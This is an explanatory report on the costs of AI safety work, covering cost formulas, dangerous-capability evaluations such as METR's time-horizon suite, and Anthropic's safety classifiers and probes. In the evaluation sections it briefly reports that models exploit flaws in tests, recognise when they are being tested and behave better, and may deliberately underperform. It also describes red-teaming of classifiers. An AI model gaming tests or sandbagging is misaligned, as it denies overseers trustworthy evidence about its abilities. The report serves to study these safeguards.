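# Fixed and Marginal Costs of AI Safety Work, and Their Effect on Smaller Developers

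## How safety costs divide into fixed, per-release and marginal parts

A company that builds an AI model spends part of its budget on keeping the model from doing harm. It tests the model for dangerous abilities before release, trains it to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, protects its trained parameters from theft, and writes documents for regulators and customers. Researchers use the term "safety tax", or "alignment tax", for the money, compute, staff time and delay that safety work adds to building and running a model. In their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developer time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money.

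The alignment tax is usually defined as the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values over an equivalent system that is not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits this definition to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The tax is hard to measure because developers do not train the same model twice, once with the safety work and once without, and because some of what counts as safety work also helps sell the product. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gives an example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay in circulation by January 2023. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, to models of similar size without that training, so on that measure the tax was negative. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) adds that data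 are also scarce because companies need not report compliance spending separately when the sum is not material, and they include it under headings such as research and development.

Leike sorts the tax by whether the developer loses performance, development effort, or time before deployment. Sorting it instead by what makes it grow helps show how it affects large and small developers.

A fixed cost stays the same however many models a developer releases and however many queries it serves. A written safety policy is a plain example. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year, and a company with ten models needs one framework just as a company with one model does. A per-release cost comes round again with each new model.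 Under the same section a developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more query or user, such as the compute that a classifier (a separate model, or a small detector inside the main one, that flags harmful inputs or outputs) uses to check one more message. (Jensen and colleagues use "marginal" more loosely, for the whole difference between the aligned and the unaligned system.)

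A step cost jumps when a model or a company crosses a threshold. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the threshold for a "large" frontier developer at more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. A frontier developer below that threshold must produce a short transparency report, while a large one must also produce the framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports to a state office.

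### The cost function

A developer's safety bill for one year is then

total = F + r × M + v × Q

where F is the fixed programme, r the number of releases, M the cost per release, Q the volume served and v the safety cost per unit of volume. A step cost needs no term of its own, since it is a jump in F or in M. If passing the $500 million line added $5 million to a company's F (an assumed figure), the company would pay an extra 1% of revenue for having earned its last dollar.

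Dividing the total cost by Q gives the cost per query, (F + r × M) / Q + v. As volume grows, the fraction shrinks but v stays the same. Economists call this fall in unit cost economies of scale. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as a business with many such economies, because spending is heavy up front and service is cheap afterwards. Average cost therefore drops with output, and the industry tends towards a few large firms. Only the F and M parts of safety spending strengthen that tendency.

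The v in the formula is an average, and individual queries can differ widely from it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving very expensive checks for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. A hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions comes to roughly a 10% tax on the whole system, by the post's arithmetic. If a share p of queries costs k times the normal amount, the overhead is p × (k − 1). In a similar example from Leike's essay, a model must produce four answers and keep the best on 10% of tasks. He puts the tax at 40%, but the formula gives 30%, because the developer would have paid for one of the four answers anyway.

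Fixed and marginal costs also affect different decisions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) shows this formally. A fixed cost common to all of a firm's options cancels out when the firm compares them, provided it stays in the market, while an extra variable cost lowers the return on every deployment. A large fixed cost should therefore mainly affect which firms survive, with little effect on a surviving firm's price per query. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) raises the same concern about survival, using a theoretical model of one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In that model, a legal minimum for safety raises safety investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

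Delay fits the formula badly because a month's wait does not cost every developer the same. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that ordinary models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary hold-up. Leike counts the cost of delay as lost sales to customers who would have paid in the meantime, so by that measure it grows with the number of customers waiting. The problem for a company living on its investors' cash is that it pays its staff for the month whether or not it has anything to sell.

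### A worked example

Two hypothetical laboratories each spend $5 million a year on a fixed safety programme, $1 million on safety work per release, and 2% of revenue on running costs such as classifiers. The smaller one earns $20 million a year and releases one model, while the larger one earns $20 billion and releases ten.

| | Small laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20m | $20,000m |
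| Fixed programme (F) | $5m | $5m |
| Releases (r × M) | $1m | $10m |
| Running costs (v × Q) | $0.4m | $400m |
| Total | $6.4m | $415m |
| Share of revenue | 32% | 2.1% |

The large laboratory spends 65 times as much, but its burden is far lighter. A simulation by Wu and Liu shows the same pattern. Their startup has revenue of $2 million and their "tech giant" $20 million. Both pay $200,000 in fixed compliance costs plus 5% of revenue, which comes to 15% of revenue for the startup and 6% for the larger firm. When the fixed part triples, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the larger firm's falls from 22% to 20%. Wu and Liu are both executives of PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving startup, and have an interest in the answer. More importantly, they assumed the same fixed cost for both firms, which guarantees that the smaller firm bears a heavier burden relative to its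 revenue.

The gap narrows if the two laboratories need fixed programmes of different sizes. Suppose the large laboratory needs one costing $500 million, because its models can do more damage and more people want to steal them, while the small laboratory can manage with $0.5 million. The large laboratory's total bill rises to $910 million, or 4.6% of its revenue, and the small laboratory now pays $1.9 million, or 9.5%. The small laboratory's share of revenue falls from about 15 times the large one's to about twice.

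The remaining gap comes entirely from M, the cost per release. In the relaxed version, the fixed cost F is 2.5% of revenue and running costs are 2% for both laboratories, but a single $1 million release costs the small laboratory 5% of its revenue, while ten such releases cost the large one 0.05%. Even if F were zero, the small laboratory would spend 7% of its revenue on safety. A release cost that is the same for every developer affects a small one much as a fixed programme does, and it falls only if a weaker model needs less testing.

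The dispute over small developers therefore depends on how far the required safety work varies with size and risk. The case for a roughly equal F rests on a familiar argument about regulation in general. The OECD's *Regulating in a fast changing and complex world* holds that regulation creates fixed costs which "disproportionately penalise new and small firms". *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a large firm can afford a compliance team, whereas a small one must either hire outside consultants, which is expensive, or develop the expertise itself, which is slow. On this account, the small firm may even pay more for the same work. However, the paper favours taxing AI over regulating it, and it doesn't measure these costs.

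However, small firms may never have to do much of the most demanding safety work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses one such duty, which is to present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. The paper expects this duty to cover only a handful of companies, which could absorb the cost because frontier development takes so many resources. If so, F is small for everyone else because the law applies the duty only above a threshold.

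Leike thought most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, and that a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken similar effort. But he added that in practice a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team. That larger team reflects what a company chooses to spend rather than what the work requires, and only required spending burdens a smaller competitor. If a large laboratory spends $500 million out of caution or for its reputation, other developers' costs do not rise. Even if its models need that much spending to be safe, a small laboratory's weaker models may not.

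Jensen and colleagues model a developer that splits its compute between performance and safety. Performance is p = B × Xp^β, where Xp is the compute used for performance, and safety is s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ), where Xs is the compute used for safety. The constants A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β determine how quickly safety and performance respond to more of it. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. To keep s constant, the developer must increase Xs in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α).

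If θ is zero, every developer needs the same amount of safety compute, and the equal-F example is right. If θβ/α is one, safety takes the same share of compute at every size, and above one it takes a larger share for larger developers. With α and β both at one half, as in one of the paper's illustrations, a developer with ten times the performance compute needs about three times the safety compute when θ is 0.5, ten times when it is 1 and a hundred times when it is 2. Nobody knows which case describes current models. Jensen and colleagues vary θ over a range rather than estimate it, and they note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Their formula also holds the level of safety constant, although society might reasonably want more capable models to be safer.

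### Four kinds of smaller developer

Small developers face quite different safety costs. The largest group build products on another firm's model and never train one. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies run customer-service chatbots. The supplier's safety training benefits every agency, and each agency can add training on its own data that benefits only itself. Such a startup directly pays little F and almost no M for the underlying model, but it contributes to the supplier's costs through the access fee. If the fee is charged per token (the fragment of text suppliers use to measure usage), the startup pays for the supplier's fixed cost as a marginal cost. It still has to pay for the safety of its own application, and in Tsoy's model it also bears the cost of accidents, which grows with the number of tokens it uses.

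Other companies fine-tune a trained model, which means adapting it with further training. They inherit the original developer's safety work but may need to check that fine-tuning hasn't undone it. In Europe, few of them take on a model developer's legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models gives the Commission's non-binding reading of the AI Act. Under that reading, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document the modification.

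A company that trains its own closed model and serves it from its own machines pays every cost in the formula. It has no supplier to share F with, and legal thresholds apply to it directly. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), which brings additional duties of evaluation, incident reporting and security.

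The remaining kind of developer releases its model's weights, so that others can download, run and modify the model. The developer keeps F and M, but much of Q moves to machines it does not control. The running cost of safety then falls to whoever operates the copies, if they choose to pay it. One company can belong to two of these groups. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, sells access to its models and in 2026 also released a video model with open weights.

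### What to divide by

MiniMax's accounts also show how much the relative size of a safety cost depends on the figure it is compared with. The accounts do not show the company's safety spending, so this comparison uses the $6 million that the invented small laboratory paid for its fixed programme and one release, and sets it against MiniMax's real figures. Revenue and research spending for 2024 come from MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*, prepared for its stock-market listing. The 2025 revenue and the cash balance come from MiniMax (2026), its results for the first half of 2026.

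| Denominator | MiniMax's figure | An assumed $6m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $30.5m | 19.7% |
| Revenue, 2025 | $79.0m | 7.6% |
| Research and development, 2024 | $189.0m | 3.2% |
| Cash balance, end of 2025 | $1,050.3m | 0.6% |

The same programme can be a fifth of the company's revenue or a negligible share of its cash, depending on the measure. Revenue is the most volatile of these measures. MiniMax had none in 2022, although it spent $10.6 million on research, so any safety cost would have been an infinite share of revenue. For a young company with investors behind it, total investment is a better guide to whether it can afford the work, while revenue is more useful for judging whether customers can eventually pay for it.

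Training cost is the natural comparison for M, since a developer that has just paid to train a model must decide whether to pay for the tests too. By this measure, fine-tuners look heavily burdened because they spend so little on training. Wu and Liu's figures for their own company, PerceptIn, make compliance look similarly burdensome. They put it at $344,000 for an average deployment project, 2.3 times the $150,000 spent on research and development. An impact study for the European AI Act had estimated compliance at about 17% of a product's development cost. But the $150,000 presumably covers the engineering for one project, not everything PerceptIn had spent on developing its vehicles.

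Headcount is the best measure of work that cannot be divided. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. A ten-person safety team would be 2.6% of that workforce but half of a twenty-person startup's. A startup that needs a third of a security engineer must either hire a whole one or pay for a consultant's time.

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide which developers to exempt. To avoid over-burdening smaller startups, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute test in the bill that became the state's frontier law. The final revenue threshold was $500 million. MiniMax's 2025 revenue was below both thresholds, although the company spent $180.3 million on research in the first nine months of that year. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $116.6 million, already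 above the committee's threshold.

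## Evaluations: what is built once and what must be repeated

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or operating for long periods outside human control. Testers build part of it once and repeat the rest for every model. Much of the public record comes from METR, a US nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy. Its main suite measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Prices for tests of weapons or hacking skills are harder to find, so this section uses general tests of coding and research instead.

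### Building the test

The work begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and which abilities they would need from the AI. Experts write it once and revise it when a new ability creates another way to cause harm, so it is a fixed cost.

Writing the tasks is a fixed cost too, and usually a larger one. *AgentSynth* (2025) collects labour figures from earlier benchmarks. People spent about 4.4 hours on each task in OSWorld, a 412-task test of desktop computer use, and about 17.1 hours on each of the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. The paper prices this labour at $2 to $25 an hour, so each task in TheAgentCompany would cost $34 to $425. Security researchers charge far more. At an assumed $100 an hour, the roughly 3,000 hours of work on TheAgentCompany would cost about $300,000.

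AI models can now write some evaluation tasks cheaply. *SecProbe* (2026) generates cybersecurity tasks from real software for about $0.64 each in model fees, or a projected $226 or so for a set of 353. But people had designed the workflow and decided what kind of task it should produce. When METR asked models to design new evaluations from scratch, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

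A score on these tasks means little unless we know how hard they are for people. Kwa, West and colleagues therefore timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of METR's original 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). These human baselines took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. In a comment on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Thomas Kwa said they cost over $150,000, not counting payments to task writers and the baselining infrastructure. That is roughly $60 an hour if the sum covered all 2,529 hours. Developers in a separate study received $150 an hour, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the same hours would have cost about $380,000.

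A baseline is also a fixed cost, because it serves every later model, but that cost rises with the length of the task. Excluding very short tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR averages only the successful times, so it needed about two attempts for each usable time. At that rate, a tester who wants two usable times per task needs about four attempts. If the tester pays $60 an hour and every attempt runs to full length, a 16-hour task costs $3,840 to baseline, and a task of one working month (167 hours) costs about $40,000.

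METR has mostly not paid for human baselines on its longest tasks. In January it reported that it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). The estimates can be poor. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the tasks, says that they recruited a playtester and that both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. METR's data gave the easy version of that task 18 hours and the hard version 10. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that uncertainty about human times widens the confidence intervals on models' time horizons by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation. Cheap baselines are therefore adequate for following a trend, but a weaker basis for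 deciding whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

The test software gives the model its tools and records what it does. METR built its own in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This fixed cost occasionally recurs, because a tester who changes software must rerun some older models to keep scores comparable. When METR ran five models on both systems, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old one.

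Grading a model's attempts at a task can be a fixed or a per-release cost. METR's original tasks have automatic scoring, which someone writes once. PaperBench, which tests whether a model can replicate 20 research papers, has a fixed marking scheme of 8,316 criteria, but an AI judge must apply it again for each model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts that judging at $1,320 per run. Open-ended tasks can need human markers every time, as METR's evaluation-design task did.

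### Testing each model

Before the main runs, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix failures unrelated to ability. An unreleased model also needs access controls. For an open-weight model, METR must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and does not keep a copy of the private tasks.

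Elicitation must be repeated for each release, and its cost tends to grow with the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tester who keeps last year's limit to save money may therefore underestimate this year's model. But spending more does not always help. Hugging Face cites a web-browsing test on which one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

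The runs themselves are the easiest step to price. METR gives a model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 attempts in total, but it does not publish the bill. Hugging Face collected these prices for other tests:

| Test | One full run | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 | Measured |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 | Measured |
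| RE-Bench | 7 machine-learning research problems | $140–$840 | Estimated, hardware only |
| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | Estimated |
| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 | Estimated |

A full safety assessment uses several such tests and repeats them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once, or roughly $4,400 per model. Hugging Face calculates that running each test eight times, enough for a statistically credible result, would bring the total to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. *SecProbe* budgets less, about $5,000 to run its 353 tasks once on nine models with two scaffolds each, or about $280 per model and scaffold pair.

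Evaluations with longer tasks cost more. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 long software tasks, and an average attempt at one uses 27.2 million tokens. Six attempts at each task would use about 3.3 billion tokens. If every token were charged at the ordinary input price, this would cost about $650 with GPT-5.6-Luna, at the price given in *SecProbe*, and about $49,000 with Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model from 2025. A developer testing its own model pays for computing instead of the list price, but it still pays more if the model is larger or works for longer.

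Testers can shorten some tests. Hugging Face reports that question-and-answer benchmarks still rank models in nearly the same order when computing is cut by a factor of 100 to 200. For agents, which take many steps on each task, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A correct ranking is also not enough for a safety test, because the developer wants to know whether its model can do a particular dangerous thing at all.

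Experts review the runs after they finish. METR's software flags attempts in which the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and several people check them. Desai and colleagues saw such behaviour in 13.8% of attempts. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce 138 cases. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every case (an assumed time), they would need 138 hours in total. Review time also depends on the model, because one that cheats more often or more cleverly takes longer to check.

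METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks from access to final score. A shortage of skilled people may limit the work more than a shortage of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

The last step is the report, for which a tester can reuse the template, but the findings apply to one version of one system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under their proposal, auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance, and would conduct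 a new review after a new release or a serious incident. A developer that updates a model often could then pay for several reports on a single product.

### How long a suite lasts

An evaluation suite is a fixed cost with a limited life. If a suite costs B to build and is used for N releases, each release's share of the building cost is B/N, in addition to the cost of running the suite. A suite costing $6 million (an invented figure) adds $1 million to each of six releases, but $3 million to each of two. METR had published time horizons for 33 models by the time it revised its original suite, so the $150,000 it spent on human baselines came to about $4,500 per model.

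The commonest way for a suite to wear out is saturation, when models complete nearly all of it and their scores stop telling them apart. For a suite like METR's, a simple formula gives a rough lifetime:

L = D × log₂(T / h)

Here T is the longest task length the suite measures reliably, h is the current model's time horizon, and D is the time that horizons take to double. If h is one hour and T is 16 hours, horizons can double four times before they reach the suite's limit. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, so the suite would last about 17 or 12 months. The actual interval was 13 months, from April 2025, when METR published a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can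 barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the model's estimated horizon as at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The same formula shows why extending a suite is expensive. Raising the limit from 16 to 32 hours adds one more doubling, or about three to four months, but each new task takes twice as long to baseline. The next extension would add the same few months and cost twice as much again. A developer at the frontier therefore needs a rising B just to keep N constant.

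METR has had to do a lot of this upkeep. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the new version. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) found that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

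Other tests have become saturated about as quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lasted about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. A single model release can also saturate a sizable share of a benchmark suite. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tests models without written reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only four.

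A suite can also stop being useful while models still fail some of its problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, as a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Some of the apparent room for improvement therefore came from errors in the tests, and the benchmark would stay useful for less time than its scores suggested.

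Tests also lose value when models recognise them. METR's *Progress Report* says that AI systems can typically detect when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better in response. This mainly undermines tests of how a model tends to behave, but METR also worries that capable models might deliberately underperform on tests of ability. Adding harder tasks would not solve this. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it does not know whether they are feasible, and has improved the automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Both add to the cost of a test suite, and the monitoring must be repeated for every model.

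### Who gets more use from a suite

A large laboratory pays less per release for an evaluation suite because it releases more models. If the $6 million suite lasts one year, a laboratory with ten releases pays $600,000 for each, while one with a single release pays the full $6 million. But more releases do not reduce the yearly bill, B/L, which is $6 million for both. As with any fixed cost, the large laboratory's advantage is mostly its greater revenue.

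However, a test suite that has become too easy for the leading laboratories' models can still give an informative score to a developer a year behind the frontier. METR has measured open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking by the same method as the leading closed ones. If the weaker model fails the hardest tasks by a wide margin, the developer has reasonable evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested, and may not need the more expensive tests that would follow a high score.

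The follower saves on construction, because by the time it needs the suite somebody else has written the tasks, timed people on them and found many of the faults. If adapting an existing suite costs $300,000 (an assumed figure), the cost to a laboratory with $20 million in revenue drops from 30% of revenue to 1.5%. This saving depends on the builder being willing to share the suite or run it for others. If the follower's models improve as fast as the leaders', it will still exhaust the suite just as quickly, only a year later.

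The follower still has to pay for its own runs, and Hugging Face argues that this is already a barrier. A few thousand dollars is negligible beside a training run of $50 million to $100 million, but a group that can afford to fine-tune a small model may be unable to afford the benchmarks that other researchers take seriously. Some older tasks are also less informative than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

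A developer may also find no existing test suite that fits its model. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they do not test whether a video model makes convincing impersonations. A small company that is among the first to offer a new kind of output may have to build the first test itself and spread the cost over only one or two releases.

Specialised models cause a similar problem, since a company's model can be far behind in general ability and still lead in its own field. For example, a low score on coding tasks is weak evidence that a small developer's biological design tool is safe. METR has found that time horizons in different fields grow at similar rates but from very different levels, so a result in one field is a poor guide to the level in another.

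Leakage affects late users of a suite most, because tasks and solutions spread online and enter training data over time. Of 91 METR tasks whose privacy Kwa listed in his comment, only 32 were fully private. Another 35 had public solutions, which a model could easily memorise in 18 cases. A model trained on the answers will usually look more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this errs on the side of caution, but it could lead a small developer to pay for safeguards its model does not need. Using only the private tasks avoids the problem but makes the results less precise. Kwa estimates that cutting the original 170 tasks to those 32 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide.

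## Classifiers: a development cost followed by a cost on every query

A developer pays most of the cost of an evaluation before it releases the model. It builds a classifier once but then runs it on every message, so it keeps paying for as long as people use the model. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which has published the relative running costs of several systems built to stop people from using its Claude models to develop weapons of mass destruction.

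### Building a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic made the first of these systems. Anthropic started with written rules, called a constitution, that list what the model may and may not discuss. The chemical-weapons version lists buying restricted chemicals as forbidden, and common medicines and school chemistry as permitted.

A language model then writes example requests and answers for the items on both lists. Software discards the unusable examples and varies the wording of the rest, so that the classifier learns the subject rather than particular phrases. The harmless examples teach the classifier what to allow, and adding those from the permitted list improved its robustness by over 40%.

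Next, the developer fine-tunes a small language model on the examples until it can score a text for harm. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for the user's message and another for Claude's answer. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

The developer must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a text. A low threshold catches more attacks but refuses more innocent customers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. On one set of ordinary conversations, refusals could rise by no more than half a percentage point.

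Finally, people try to break the system on purpose, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and paid them $95,000 in total, mostly as rewards for successful attacks. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, so they earned about $20 an hour. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for security researchers, the same work would have cost $472,000. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product, so Anthropic built a cheaper version with far fewer refusals and tested it with automated attacks. The running cost that Anthropic published is for this later version, not the prototype that people spent thousands of hours testing.

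Nearly all of this work is a fixed cost, F in the earlier formula, and it grows with the number of dangers the developer wants to cover. Adding protection against hacking, for instance, means writing new rules, generating new examples and testing again.

### What it costs to run

Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 real exchanges, priced the tokens at Anthropic's public rates, and estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The average exchange had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Because 97% of the tokens were input, the result depends mostly on the ratio of the input price of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model used for the classifiers, to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger model they guarded.

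The same classifier would therefore add proportionally more to the serving costs of a developer of small models than to those of a developer of large ones. If a developer's main product is about the size of Haiku, a Haiku-sized classifier roughly doubles the cost of serving it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* about monitoring a model with another of comparable ability.

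A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four Anthropic systems:

| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Rough addition to inference cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

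The 3.5 is a percentage of the compute that the previous classifiers used, not of the compute that Claude uses. Multiplying it by 23.7% gives the 0.8% in the table, and the other additions to inference compute were calculated the same way. These figures are approximations because the systems in the two papers differ. The "previous system" in the 2026 paper checked answers with a smaller model than the 2025 system did, and it guarded a different version of Claude. Still, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a similar figure, roughly 1%, for the final system on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

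The exchange classifier judges each answer together with the message that prompted it. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it at about half the previous rate, but it cost 50% more because it used a larger model to check answers.

The cascade cut that cost by a factor of 5.4. A cheap screen checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the main classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

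C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the screen, c₂ the cost of the main classifier and f the share of traffic that the screen sends on. Anthropic's screen cost about a third as much as its main classifier and sent on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the screen accounts for about 77% of it. Not all of the 5.4-fold saving came from the cascade. The new main classifier, running alone on a newer model with faster software, already cost only a third as much as the exchange classifier.

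To save more, Anthropic had to reduce the screen's compute, so it switched to a linear probe. When a model processes text, it produces many numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic sent on, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving they report. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

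Red-teaming gave no sign that making the classifiers cheaper made the system less safe. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. They would have found 1.7 at the rate they had found them in the cascade without a probe, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% in 2025, but that figure is based on about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. The previous system in the 2026 comparison refused 0.073%, which makes the improvement look much smaller.

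Refusals are also a marginal cost, because each one may annoy a paying customer, and some developers would face more of them than others. In chemistry conversations, the 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless queries, and they wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. A small company that sells to professional chemists could lose far more business to refusals than the average for a general chatbot suggests.

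Other developers may have much higher running costs. OpenAI reports in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which adds up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI's system covers more kinds of harm than Anthropic's, including self-harm and unsafe images, so the two figures do not show which company is more efficient.

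### Why the cheaper system takes more work

The final system combines a probe and a separate classifier. The developer has to build both, decide how much weight to give each, and connect them to the software that serves the model. Fourteen of the 2026 paper's 29 authors worked on the infrastructure for probes and classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues do not put a price on that time. They say infrastructure bugs can defeat even a perfect classifier, so the developer must test the whole system end to end. In the 2025 prototype, one such bug let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

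Probes also tie the safety system to one model. A separate classifier needs only the text of the conversation, so a developer can use it with a new model after some checks. But each weight in a probe applies to a particular activation in a particular model. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would have about 188,000 weights, all useless in a model with a different internal structure. Even a retrained version of the same model may represent harmful content differently.

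Fitting a new probe is quick. Anthropic's needed only a quarter of the available training examples, and its engineers could test several versions at once. But the developer must also reset the thresholds and have people attack the system again, which takes much longer. Using a probe therefore turns part of the fixed cost into a cost for each release.

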